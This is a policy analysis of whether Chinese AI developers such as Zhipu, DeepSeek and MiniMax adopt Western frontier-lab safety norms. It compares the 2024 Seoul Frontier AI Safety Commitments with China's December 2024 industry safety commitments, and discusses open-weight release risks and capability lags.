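# Do Chinese AI developers adopt the safety norms of Western frontier labs?

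## The question, the companies and what counts as adopting a norm

Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. Over the past few years, the Western companies that build such models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have adopted several norms for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control. Under these norms, a developer publishes its plan for handling such risks, names the capabilities that would trigger safeguards or a halt, tests each model before release and reports the results.

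Chinese companies began making formal safety commitments in 2024. In May, Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer known abroad as Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments announced at the AI Seoul Summit (the Seoul commitments). In December, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), an industry body guided by the industry ministry, issued its own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (the Chinese commitments). People still disagree about how much either document has changed practices inside Chinese companies.

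The question matters because of a common argument against an AI lab slowing down. If one lab declines to build a dangerous system, the argument goes, someone else will build it anyway, so the lab gives up its position and the world is no safer. People who make this argument often add that whoever builds it instead will be less careful.

That someone could be another American lab, but in this argument it is usually a Chinese one, because the US government could slow every American lab with a single law but can't order a company in Hangzhou to stop training. US House Speaker Mike Johnson made the argument in September 2026, when he told reporters there could be no moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China". He added that companies that wanted to slow down by themselves should do so, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive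 edge* (2026).

The labs share this worry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The essay as a whole calls for slower progress, so Amodei treats competition from these powers as a reason to build AI, but not to build it at full speed. An Anthropic policy paper names the Chinese Communist Party as the rival and urges America and its allies not to make it easier for the party to catch up.

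### What the norms ask for

A safety framework is a developer's published document saying how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Its binding part is the capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, has one such threshold, called "High", for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it could give a person with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before it releases the model. Setting a threshold early commits the developer before it knows whether its next model will reach it, and before much money depends on the answer.

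Staged release means making a model available in steps, with testing or safeguards between them. Zhipu did this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills. It first gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Outsiders can now download GLM-5.3, which is a different kind of access from the earlier steps.

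The difference lies in the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Whoever has them has the model. The UK's AI Security Institute draws the line this way in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*: with a closed model the weights stay private and users reach it only through an interface that the developer controls, while anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. (Open source is a stronger term. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves it for releases that include the training data and code as well.)

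A developer that runs its model on its own servers can refuse requests, close accounts, patch flaws or take the model offline. Once it posts the weights, it can do none of this to the copies other people have downloaded, and it doesn't know where all of them are. It can replace the original file with a safer version, but only people who want that version will install it, and anyone with some skill can train the refusals out of the old one. The Decoder notes in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, its report on AISI's findings, that safeguards on open models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access.

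In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users, and turn them into working one-click attacks for roughly $1,000 each. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, summarizes the finding. If a developer discovers such an ability only after publishing the weights, a commitment to stop at a certain threshold can no longer prevent the release. For an open-weight developer, the safety norms therefore depend almost entirely on the tests before release.

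### The Chinese developers

Competition at the American frontier is largely among three companies, while dozens of companies in China produce competitive models, as Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Seven of these Chinese companies come up most often in debates about safety.

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. It was founded in 2019 and released the first of its GLM models in March 2021, well before ChatGPT, according to the history in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. It is now listed in Hong Kong. Zhipu is the most revealing single case because it signed the Seoul safety commitments and its models are good at hacking.

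DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, began as a side project at a quantitative hedge fund. The release of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 caused the chipmaker Nvidia the largest single-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history (Stanford HAI, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, including the strongest open-weight model at the end of 2026. MiniMax, also listed in Hong Kong, makes language models that can process very long texts, as well as video and image generators.

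The other three are very large companies with several businesses besides AI. Alibaba publishes the Qwen models in many sizes, and researchers and startups worldwide build on them. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, makes Seedance, one of the most capable video generators. Tencent's Hunyuan line is known mainly for its video and 3D models.

In an October 2026 lecture, Lambert named Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu as the main Chinese companies that publish model weights. MiniMax has also published the weights of its main text models. In a summer 2025 survey of 19 Chinese labs, the newsletter Interconnects reported that MiniMax kept its image and video models closed, Tencent published weights under unusually strict licenses, and ByteDance released research models openly without committing to do the same for a flagship model. Parts of that survey will be out of date.

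Chinese AI startups have far less money than the American labs or China's tech giants. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot together had annualized revenue of only about $2 billion in August 2026, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Moonshot had raised about $7.5 billion that year, and DeepSeek was seeking a second funding round of about 50 billion yuan. Tencent and Alibaba invested around 120 billion yuan in AI in a single quarter. The startups have to keep impressing investors with new models, so delaying a release for safety would probably hurt them more than it would hurt Tencent.

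These seven are not the only Chinese AI developers. One of Gul's examples is Meituan, a food-delivery company that entered the field in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Within weeks it had one of the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Even if all seven companies behaved perfectly, people could still make the argument about "someone else" by citing other developers.

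### How far behind they are

The argument also depends on the rival being close. The most recent general estimate is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an index that combines scores from many tests on a scale meant to stay comparable over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 368 by then.

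The lag varies by date and by model. When Moonshot published the weights on November 4, the lag was only 64 days, and it grew by a day every day afterward because no better open model arrived. DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind at its launch. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days, so the strongest model available to download is Chinese.

The gap between open and closed models is wider in hacking. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months on October 16, 2026, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using the cybersecurity version of its capabilities index. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 points. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare that with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had since reached 171. They also warn that some of the scores rest on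 only a few tests.

Other measurements show similar lags. Epoch AI's general index showed an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. AISI ran its own cyber tests and found in July 2026 that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

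The measured gap between models depends a good deal on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by roughly four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, on purpose or by accident, to questions they have seen. Headlines usually report the public scores, which make the gap look smaller.

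All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones as a proxy for comparing China with the United States. The proxy works because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but it omits Chinese companies' closed models and unreleased models on both sides. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A lag in months may also be the wrong measure. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, which matters more as AI does more of the research. We also can't tell from these figures how long a Chinese lab would take to catch up if Western labs stood still.

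A lag of either three or seven months is still short enough to matter for safety norms. If a Western lab tests for a dangerous ability this winter, a Chinese developer may well have a model with that ability by next summer, possibly one that anyone can download.

### Signing, publishing, acting

Much of the disagreement about Chinese labs comes from people using "adopting a norm" to mean very different things, so it helps to separate three levels of adoption.

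- **Signing** is agreeing to a norm, as Zhipu did in Seoul.
- **Publishing** is putting out what the norm asks for, such as a safety framework with thresholds in it or the results of tests for dangerous abilities.
- **Acting** is changing a real decision because of the norm. A company delays a model, restricts who can use it or keeps back weights that it would otherwise have posted.

Anyone can check whether a company has signed a commitment, and anyone who reads Chinese and English can check what it has published. It is much harder to establish that a company has acted on a norm, because that depends on what it would have done without the norm. ByteDance paused the worldwide rollout of Seedance in 2026 after Hollywood studios threatened to sue, so the pause is evidence of the effect of copyright law and little evidence about norms for severe risks. The restricted first release of GLM-5.3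 is a better candidate, since hacking ability is a danger the norms address. Even there, one would want to know whether Zhipu's tests led to the restriction, and what had to happen before the weights were released.

The levels need not come in order. A company can test carefully and hold a model back without having signed anything, or publish a framework that its engineers never use. Of the three levels, acting affects risk most directly. Writing about developers in general, Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many actors can build powerful AI, the danger depends heavily on how they build it, including whether they are willing, or obliged, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

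### Copying a norm or arriving at it independently

Suppose a Chinese company tests its models for help with biological weapons. It may do so because Anthropic and OpenAI do and it wants to meet the same standard. Or it may have its own reasons, such as a Chinese regulator's requirement or alarm among its own engineers. The practice looks the same from outside, but the two explanations have different implications for the argument about the rival.

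If the company copied the norm, Western restraint affects practice in China, and a Western lab that drops a safeguard may loosen practice there as well. We would expect this if Amodei's "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, works across borders. If the company adopted the norm for its own reasons, the rival is more careful than the argument assumes, but Western labs are not responsible for that and their example may have little influence.

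Timing, the evidence people often look to first, can mislead about whether one developer copied another. The Chinese startups Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun all began with closed models and started publishing weights after DeepSeek-R1, as Interconnects describes. A good part of this was probably copying, but everyone could also see from R1 how much attention an open release could win, and the three companies could have made the same choice without imitating anyone. Safety practices have the same problem, since a jump in model capabilities gives Chinese and Western developers a reason to strengthen their precautions at the same time.

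Better evidence comes from details that two companies would be unlikely to invent independently. If a Chinese framework repeats the odd features of a Western one, such as its particular thresholds or its way of grading risk, that suggests the company borrowed at least the text. The timing of changes across companies also helps, because domestic rules should affect all the firms they cover at about the same time, whereas foreign influence should appear first in firms that signed international commitments or sell abroad. Testimony from people inside the companies can help explain motives, although executives tend to present themselves favourably. The most telling case would be a Western lab abandoning a practice. A Chinese company that had merely copied the practice would have little reason to continue it, so one that continued would presumably have its own reasons.

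## What the Seoul commitments require and which Chinese firms signed

The practice of publishing a safety framework began in the West. Anthropic issued the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It developed the policy with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and METR published a more general proposal for other companies later that month. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) traces this history and credits Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, with describing such rules in general as "if-then commitments". Karnofsky argued that these commitments appeal partly because people can accept them without agreeing on whether the danger is close.

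When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of its policy's thresholds, so it applied the stronger protections the policy set for that level. It tightened security around the model's weights and made the model harder to jailbreak (trick into giving answers it should refuse).

OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework before the end of 2023, and Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Governments were also seeking commitments from companies. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, eight companies agreed to "deepen" access to their future models before release. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* describes that group of companies as Western-centric. Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul six months later and asked every company that signed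 for a written framework. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, the Seoul commitments drew on the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had.

Signing therefore required little new work from those three companies. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), asked companies for frameworks "where they have not done so already", and in it OpenAI cited the framework it had adopted the year before. Zhipu was promising to write a new framework, following an approach its American competitors had designed.

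### The eight paragraphs

The commitments have a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the preamble, the companies promise to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. They also affirm existing good practices, including red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find out what it can be made to do), protecting unreleased weights from thieves and insiders, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and telling the public what a model can and cannot do.

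Under Paragraph I, companies should assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover the model's abilities, the setting in which people will use it, and how well its safeguards work.

Paragraph II requires each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The company must then check whether a model has passed a threshold and monitor how close it is to doing so. It should also explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.

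A footnote lets companies define thresholds in several ways, including by capability, as with OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry, and by risk, such as a limit on how much a model may raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. Risk thresholds are closer to what people care about, but nobody can measure the risk with much confidence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that all the policies METR studied in August 2024 used capability thresholds. The footnote also says it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold of any kind.

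Paragraph III requires a company to explain how it will choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within the thresholds. Paragraph IV requires an explicit procedure, set in advance, for when a model reaches a threshold anyway. The company may then continue developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the strongest promise in the document, and the British government put it near the top of its announcement, noting that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had made it too.

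Paragraph IV is especially demanding for open-weight developers, who lose most of their safeguards once someone downloads the model. If they followed it faithfully, they would often have to delay the release or keep the weights private. The text doesn't say this explicitly. It mentions weights only in a provision on securing unreleased ones, and it has no separate rule for developers who release them.

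Paragraphs V and VI commit companies to keep improving their methods and to assign people, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to the work. Under paragraph VII, they agree to be publicly transparent about how they are carrying out the first six paragraphs, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Even then, they should share the details with trusted parties such as their own governments. Under paragraph VIII, they agree to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in judging their models, their frameworks and whether they stick to those frameworks.

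The exception in paragraph VII is broad because the company itself weighs its trade secrets against the benefit of disclosure to everyone else. A company could use it to keep test results or security arrangements private, but it would be a weak justification for publishing no framework, because the promise to publish one appears in the preamble without that exception.

### How much the text leaves to the company

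Each company sets its own thresholds, runs or commissions its own tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The commitments don't define "severe" risk or mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although the Western frameworks they drew on were largely about such risks. The European Union's later code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four kinds of risk that need special attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A Seoul signatory could leave out any of these. It could also set its thresholds so high that no model it plans to build would reach them, and the only check is the request that it explain its choice.

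The definition of frontier AI also gives companies an argument for doing nothing, which matters particularly for China. The commitments apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On a strict reading, even Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was never a frontier model, and a company that always stayed a few months behind would never have to set a risk threshold. This reading would also excuse most of the Western signatories. Several signatories that are clearly not at the frontier, such as Canada's Cohere and South Korea's Naver, published frameworks anyway, and METR has even written a sample framework for "pre-frontier" developers.

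The wording is also weaker in the details than in the headline commitments. Companies "will" set thresholds, but these "should" come with an explanation and examples. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight paragraphs.

The commitments give a role to each company's "home government", which a footnote defines as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. Companies should take its views into account when they set thresholds, consider the results of its tests, and give it or a body it appoints the details that they can't make public. Zhipu's home government is China's. Britain publishes the list of signatories but gains no right to see Zhipu's test results. Zhipu could follow the text fairly closely by giving a Chinese ministry the full details and foreigners a summary. This was probably unavoidable, because a Chinese company could hardly have promised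 to report its models' most dangerous abilities to the British government, and an American company would not have promised to report them to the Chinese government.

Outsiders may be unable to tell a Chinese company that quietly keeps its Seoul commitments from one that ignores them. Chinese rules already require a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, but Zhang and colleagues find that these rules mainly target content and ordinary security problems, and catastrophic risks less so. A company's report to the Chinese government under those rules may have little to do with the thresholds in paragraph II of the commitments.

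Nobody enforces the commitments, and the text provides for no inspector, complaints procedure or penalty. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them in the British announcement but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". The deadline fell at the Paris summit, where governments could naturally have checked who had delivered. But that summit mostly promoted AI development and produced no concrete safety protocols, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety. Outsiders such as METR kept track of who had published.

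The argument for the commitments is that they put companies' reputations at stake. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, expected them to help the public judge whether companies were doing enough. The public can do that only if the promises are specific enough to check, and most frameworks are vague. Stelling (2025) scored the published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that a company that adopted all its peers' best practices would reach only 51%, almost triple the median score. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says that even the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

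### A norm that has moved since Seoul

The preamble allows a company's approach to "evolve" if the company says so publicly and gives its reasons. Anthropic has used that freedom more than once. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from the September 2023 original to version 3.4 in 2026.

The important change came with version 3.0 in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause model development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, roughly that one company's pause achieves little if the others continue. METR's policy director worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually because there is no fixed point at which a company must stop. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change.

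It is debatable whether the revision is compatible with what Anthropic signed. The company announced the change and gave a reason, as the preamble requires. But under paragraph IV, signatories commit not to develop a model whose risks they can't keep below their thresholds, with no exception for a company whose rivals are going ahead. As written, the Seoul text therefore doesn't allow the argument that someone else will build the model anyway, but Anthropic, which wrote the first framework, has since accepted part of that argument. A Chinese signatory looking to Anthropic for guidance would have found a firmer promise in 2024 than in 2026.

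Several governments have written the framework norm into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act will do much the same from January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. In Europe, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code of practice, which requires a framework before a model goes on the market. The Future of Life Institute links the recent burst of new and updated frameworks to these deadlines. These laws complicate any comparison with China because they are part of the reason an American company publishes a framework in 2026. Its example is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been in 2024 that a voluntary promise is enough.

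### Zhipu signs in Seoul

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 signatories that Britain and South Korea announced on May 21, 2024, the first day of the summit. Most of the others were American, and the rest included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates.

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, reports that the people behind the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, once they realized they needed firms from the world's second AI power. Singer doesn't name the companies or say how they replied, but cautions that the absence of Chinese companies other than Zhipu was "not necessarily due to lack of interest". Zhipu's reasons for accepting, and the other companies' reasons for staying out, are not public.

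One possible explanation is that Chinese companies didn't want to get ahead of their government. China had signed the Bletchley declaration but did not join the Seoul Declaration, which governments adopted at the summit. Singer suggests that fixed red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on the tech industry. He is explaining the wording of the later Chinese commitments, but the same concern could also have made a company hesitate in May. Any such pressure didn't stop Zhipu, and the state newspaper China Daily reported the company's signature in its coverage of the summit, so officials apparently saw no need to hide it.

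Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, contributed a short statement to the British announcement. He said that artificial general intelligence could transform many aspects of life but brought "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety", and that developers needed robust measures to align AI systems with human values and ethical standards. He didn't mention a framework, a threshold or the possibility of holding back a model.

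Most of the other executives were just as general, so it would be unfair to make much of that. The statements also did not reliably predict what companies did next. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the American startup Inflection AI, said he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France, but METR later counted Inflection among the companies without one. Zeng Yi, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, made the most pointed comment from that country. He said the commitments should "be supported for actions" as well as welcomed in principle, and that companies' thresholds needed to be compatible with one another, which the text does not require.

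### The later signatories and the companies that stayed out

Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on February 7, 2025, three days before the Paris summit began and signatories were due to publish a framework. 01.AI develops open-source language models and was founded by Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google and Microsoft executive. The chipmaker Nvidia and the American startup Magic joined at the same time, as the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported from a change to the official list.

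The list has apparently not changed since the February 2025 addition, which in June 2026 was still the only update logged on the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It has 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that by December 2025 none of the three had published a framework, and neither had five of the other 17. It counts IBM and Samsung among the five because their documents don't deal with severe risks in general.

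Of the seven Chinese developers that come up most often in debates about safety, only Zhipu and MiniMax have signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to hold back dangerous models. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent have not, and neither has Baidu or Huawei. Although neither has signed, Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in Zhipu, as The Hindu noted when the commitments came out, and MLex lists both as backers of MiniMax.

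DeepSeek's absence is probably the best known. In late January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1, Singer wrote that he hoped more Chinese firms would use the Paris summit to sign. MiniMax and 01.AI did, but DeepSeek, which had just drawn the world's attention to Chinese AI, did not. By then DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance had signed the Chinese commitments, so a company that didn't sign the Seoul commitments may still have made other safety promises.

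The developers most likely to go ahead if a signatory stopped have mostly not agreed to paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments. Zhipu has promised to set risk thresholds and to stop if it can't keep risks below them, but Moonshot, its closest open-weight rival, has not.

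## What China's December 2024 commitments say, compared with Seoul

On December 24, 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, seventeen Chinese companies endorsed a Chinese industry pledge called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Far fewer Chinese companies had signed the Seoul commitments. The seventeen promised to test their models before release, disclose their safety "governance measures" and set "safety risk baselines". They did not promise to publish a safety framework or name thresholds at which they would stop.

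The AIIA issued the document, but the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) drafted it, according to CAICT's report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). CAICT is a think tank and testing body under the industry ministry, so the companies signed a text written by a state institution. Singer thinks the ministry's backing gives the promises particular weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow the government's priorities.

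### The six commitments

The English text, China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), has a short preamble and six numbered commitments.

Under Commitment I, each company agrees to name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up a specialist team and manage risk throughout development and deployment. It also agrees to define "realistic safety risk baselines", adopt "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" and set out how it will identify and reduce risks. The baselines are the closest thing in the document to Seoul's thresholds.

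Under Commitment II, experts red-team each model before the company releases or updates it. For large models, the testing priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These tests would be useful to a bank or hospital choosing a model, but are less useful for finding out whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

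Commitments III and IV deal with ordinary information security and take up about a third of the text of the six commitments. Companies promise to watch for data poisoning, in which someone slips corrupted examples into a model's training data. They also promise to encrypt their data, control who can see it, and keep their models from revealing business secrets or users' private files. Finally, they agree to attack their own hardware and software to find weaknesses, and to plan how they will respond to incidents.

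In Commitment V, on transparency, companies agree to disclose their governance measures and describe what a model can do, which fields it suits and where it falls short. They also agree to tell the public about potential risks through "model documentation, service agreements, or others", so a few lines in the terms of service might be enough to comply.

In Commitment VI, companies promise to research frontier safety. This includes studying risks in new applications, such as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and robots, including "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements". They also promise to share their findings and build AI that helps with society's most pressing problems. *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of 2024 by the Beijing organization Concordia AI, singles out this commitment as the part that matches international priorities.

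The December 2024 commitments aren't limited to frontier models, so a signatory can't claim to be exempt because its models are a few months behind the frontier, as it might under the Seoul commitments.

### The seventeen companies

The official list gives legal names, and some of them are hard to recognize. "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research" is DeepSeek, "Shanghai Xiyu Technology" is MiniMax and "Beijing Zero One Everything Technology" is 01.AI. ByteDance appears as "Beijing Volcano Engine Technology", its cloud computing arm. Under their familiar names, the first signatories were:

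- **Language model startups:** DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI
- **Large technology companies:** Alibaba, its payments affiliate Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through Volcano Engine), Huawei and Tencent
- **Older AI companies:** iFlytek, known for speech recognition; SenseTime and Megvii, known for facial recognition; and 4Paradigm, which sells AI software to businesses
- **Telecoms and security:** China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary and the antivirus company 360

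This list includes six of the seven developers that come up most often in safety debates. The seventh, Moonshot, had signed neither pledge by the end of 2024. StepFun, another startup with its own large models, is also missing. By January 2026, CAICT counted 22 signatories, but its report doesn't name the new ones.

ByteDance signed through Volcano Engine, which sells cloud services and access to ByteDance's models. The document doesn't make clear whether the commitment also binds the people in other parts of the company who train those models.

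### The two texts side by side

| | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Chinese commitments (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Yes, by the Paris summit in February 2025 | No; companies disclose "governance measures" in whatever form they like |
| Capability thresholds | Companies set thresholds for intolerable risk, defined by capability or in another way | Companies set "safety risk baselines", with no definition |
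| Duty to stop | No development or deployment if safeguards can't keep the risk below the threshold | None |
| Red-teaming | Yes, aimed at severe threats | Yes, before every release or update |
| Outside testing | Companies explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | No provision, only a general acceptance of "the oversight of all stakeholders" |
| Transparency | Public account of how the company carries out the commitments, with exceptions for dangerous details and trade secrets | Governance measures, capabilities, limitations and potential risks |
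| Open-source safeguards | No separate rule | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Data security | Protection of unreleased weights | Detailed promises on training data, user data and infrastructure, with no mention of weights |
| Enforcement | None | None |

The Chinese commitments cover more subjects than the Seoul commitments, and most of them would make an AI product safer to use. The open-source clause is an advantage over Seoul, at least on paper, because publishing weights is the riskiest thing many of these companies do. But the Chinese signatories promised much less on severe risks. Concordia AI called the document the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken, but noted that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on critical risk thresholds.

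### Is a "baseline" a threshold?

The size of the gap depends on what "safety risk baselines" means. If it means thresholds, the Chinese companies have promised half of what the Seoul commitments require, and only the duty to stop is missing.

The English word "baseline" could mean a minimum standard, a limit, or a starting point for measurement. The Chinese term is 安全风险基线, in which 安全 covers both safety and security, 风险 means risk, and 基线 is literally a base line. The term appears in CAICT's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), a July 2025 reissue of the commitments whose English wording at this point is almost identical to the original's. Where the English has "realistic", the Chinese is closer to "in line with actual needs", so each company fits the baseline to its own circumstances.

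Chinese has a separate technical word for threshold, 阈值. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on managing AI risks published in the same month as the commitments, uses it to describe what the Seoul signatories promised, which was to set 风险阈值 (risk thresholds) and to suspend development and deployment when the risk was too great. The same report uses 风险基线 (risk baselines) in a passage about Singapore, where a public toolkit lets developers test their models against a set standard. The people who drafted the Chinese commitments therefore had the word for Seoul's thresholds at hand and chose another one, which is hard to attribute to translation.

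CAICT doesn't completely separate baselines from thresholds, though. Its 2026 report uses 安全基线 (safety baseline) for OpenAI's rule that only models up to a certain level of risk may be deployed. The summary mixes in details from an older version of OpenAI's framework, but it clearly describes a threshold, meaning a limit with consequences. Elsewhere, CAICT advises companies to set a safety baseline while they are still planning a model, as a uniform standard for approving it. When it describes METR's work on dangerous abilities, however, it uses 能力阈值, the exact equivalent of "capability threshold".

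The Chinese text therefore allows a company to treat its baseline as a threshold, for example by ruling that no model may launch if it gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. But another company could meet the commitment equally well by setting a baseline for how often its chatbot must refuse to produce banned content and never testing for anything worse. Commitment I attaches no consequence to missing a baseline, so even the first company would have to add the duty to stop on its own initiative.

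CAICT's 2024 report advises organizations to delay or cancel a deployment when a high-priority risk would have a large impact on a particular use and they can't reduce it soon. The advice is based on weighing costs and benefits, and it covers deployment but not training. Still, it is closer to Seoul's duty to stop than anything in the commitments from the same month.

### One dangerous test result under both texts

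A Chinese company could be a month from publishing a new model's weights when tests show that the model can give an untrained person serious help in producing a dangerous pathogen.

If the company has signed the Seoul commitments, it compares the result with the thresholds it has set. Suppose one of them resembles OpenAI's "High" level for biology, so the model has crossed it. The company must then follow the procedure it wrote in advance. It can train the model to refuse, filter questions about pathogens or check who its users are, and then judge whether the remaining risk is below the threshold. These safeguards may work while the model runs on the company's own servers, but they probably won't once anyone can download it, so the company has to keep the weights private, find a way to remove the dangerous knowledge permanently, or abandon the model. It must also tell the public how it applied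 its framework, leaving out any details that would help an attacker.

All this assumes that the company hasn't used Seoul's loopholes by setting its threshold too high for this result to count or by denying that its model is at the frontier.

Now suppose the company has signed only the Chinese commitments. Its safety team assesses the result and follows the company's process for reducing risks. It compares the model with the company's baseline for biological misuse, if there is one. Otherwise, the company moves on to taking "appropriate" measures for an open-source release and telling the public about potential risks. It could train the model to refuse questions about pathogens, put a warning in the documentation and post the weights on schedule. I think most biosecurity experts would say that only withholding the weights is appropriate for such a model, but nothing specific in the document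 supports that reading.

The company might also never have run the test. Commitment II's priorities include healthcare but not weapons, so a signatory can red-team a model thoroughly without testing for pathogen risks. Seoul signatories also choose their own tests, but they have promised to look for severe risks.

Chinese law adds a check that neither pledge contains. According to Concordia AI, regulators get access to the model behind a public chatbot before launch, and both provincial and national authorities have to approve it. But the required security assessment is mostly about content, so it could easily miss the problem in this example.

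### How much of it came from Seoul

Singer argues that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones, citing similar promises and "sometimes identical language". In both texts, companies promise to red-team their models, build internal safety structures, disclose capabilities and limitations, support research on risks and apply frontier AI to the world's problems. Both are also presented as industry self-regulation.

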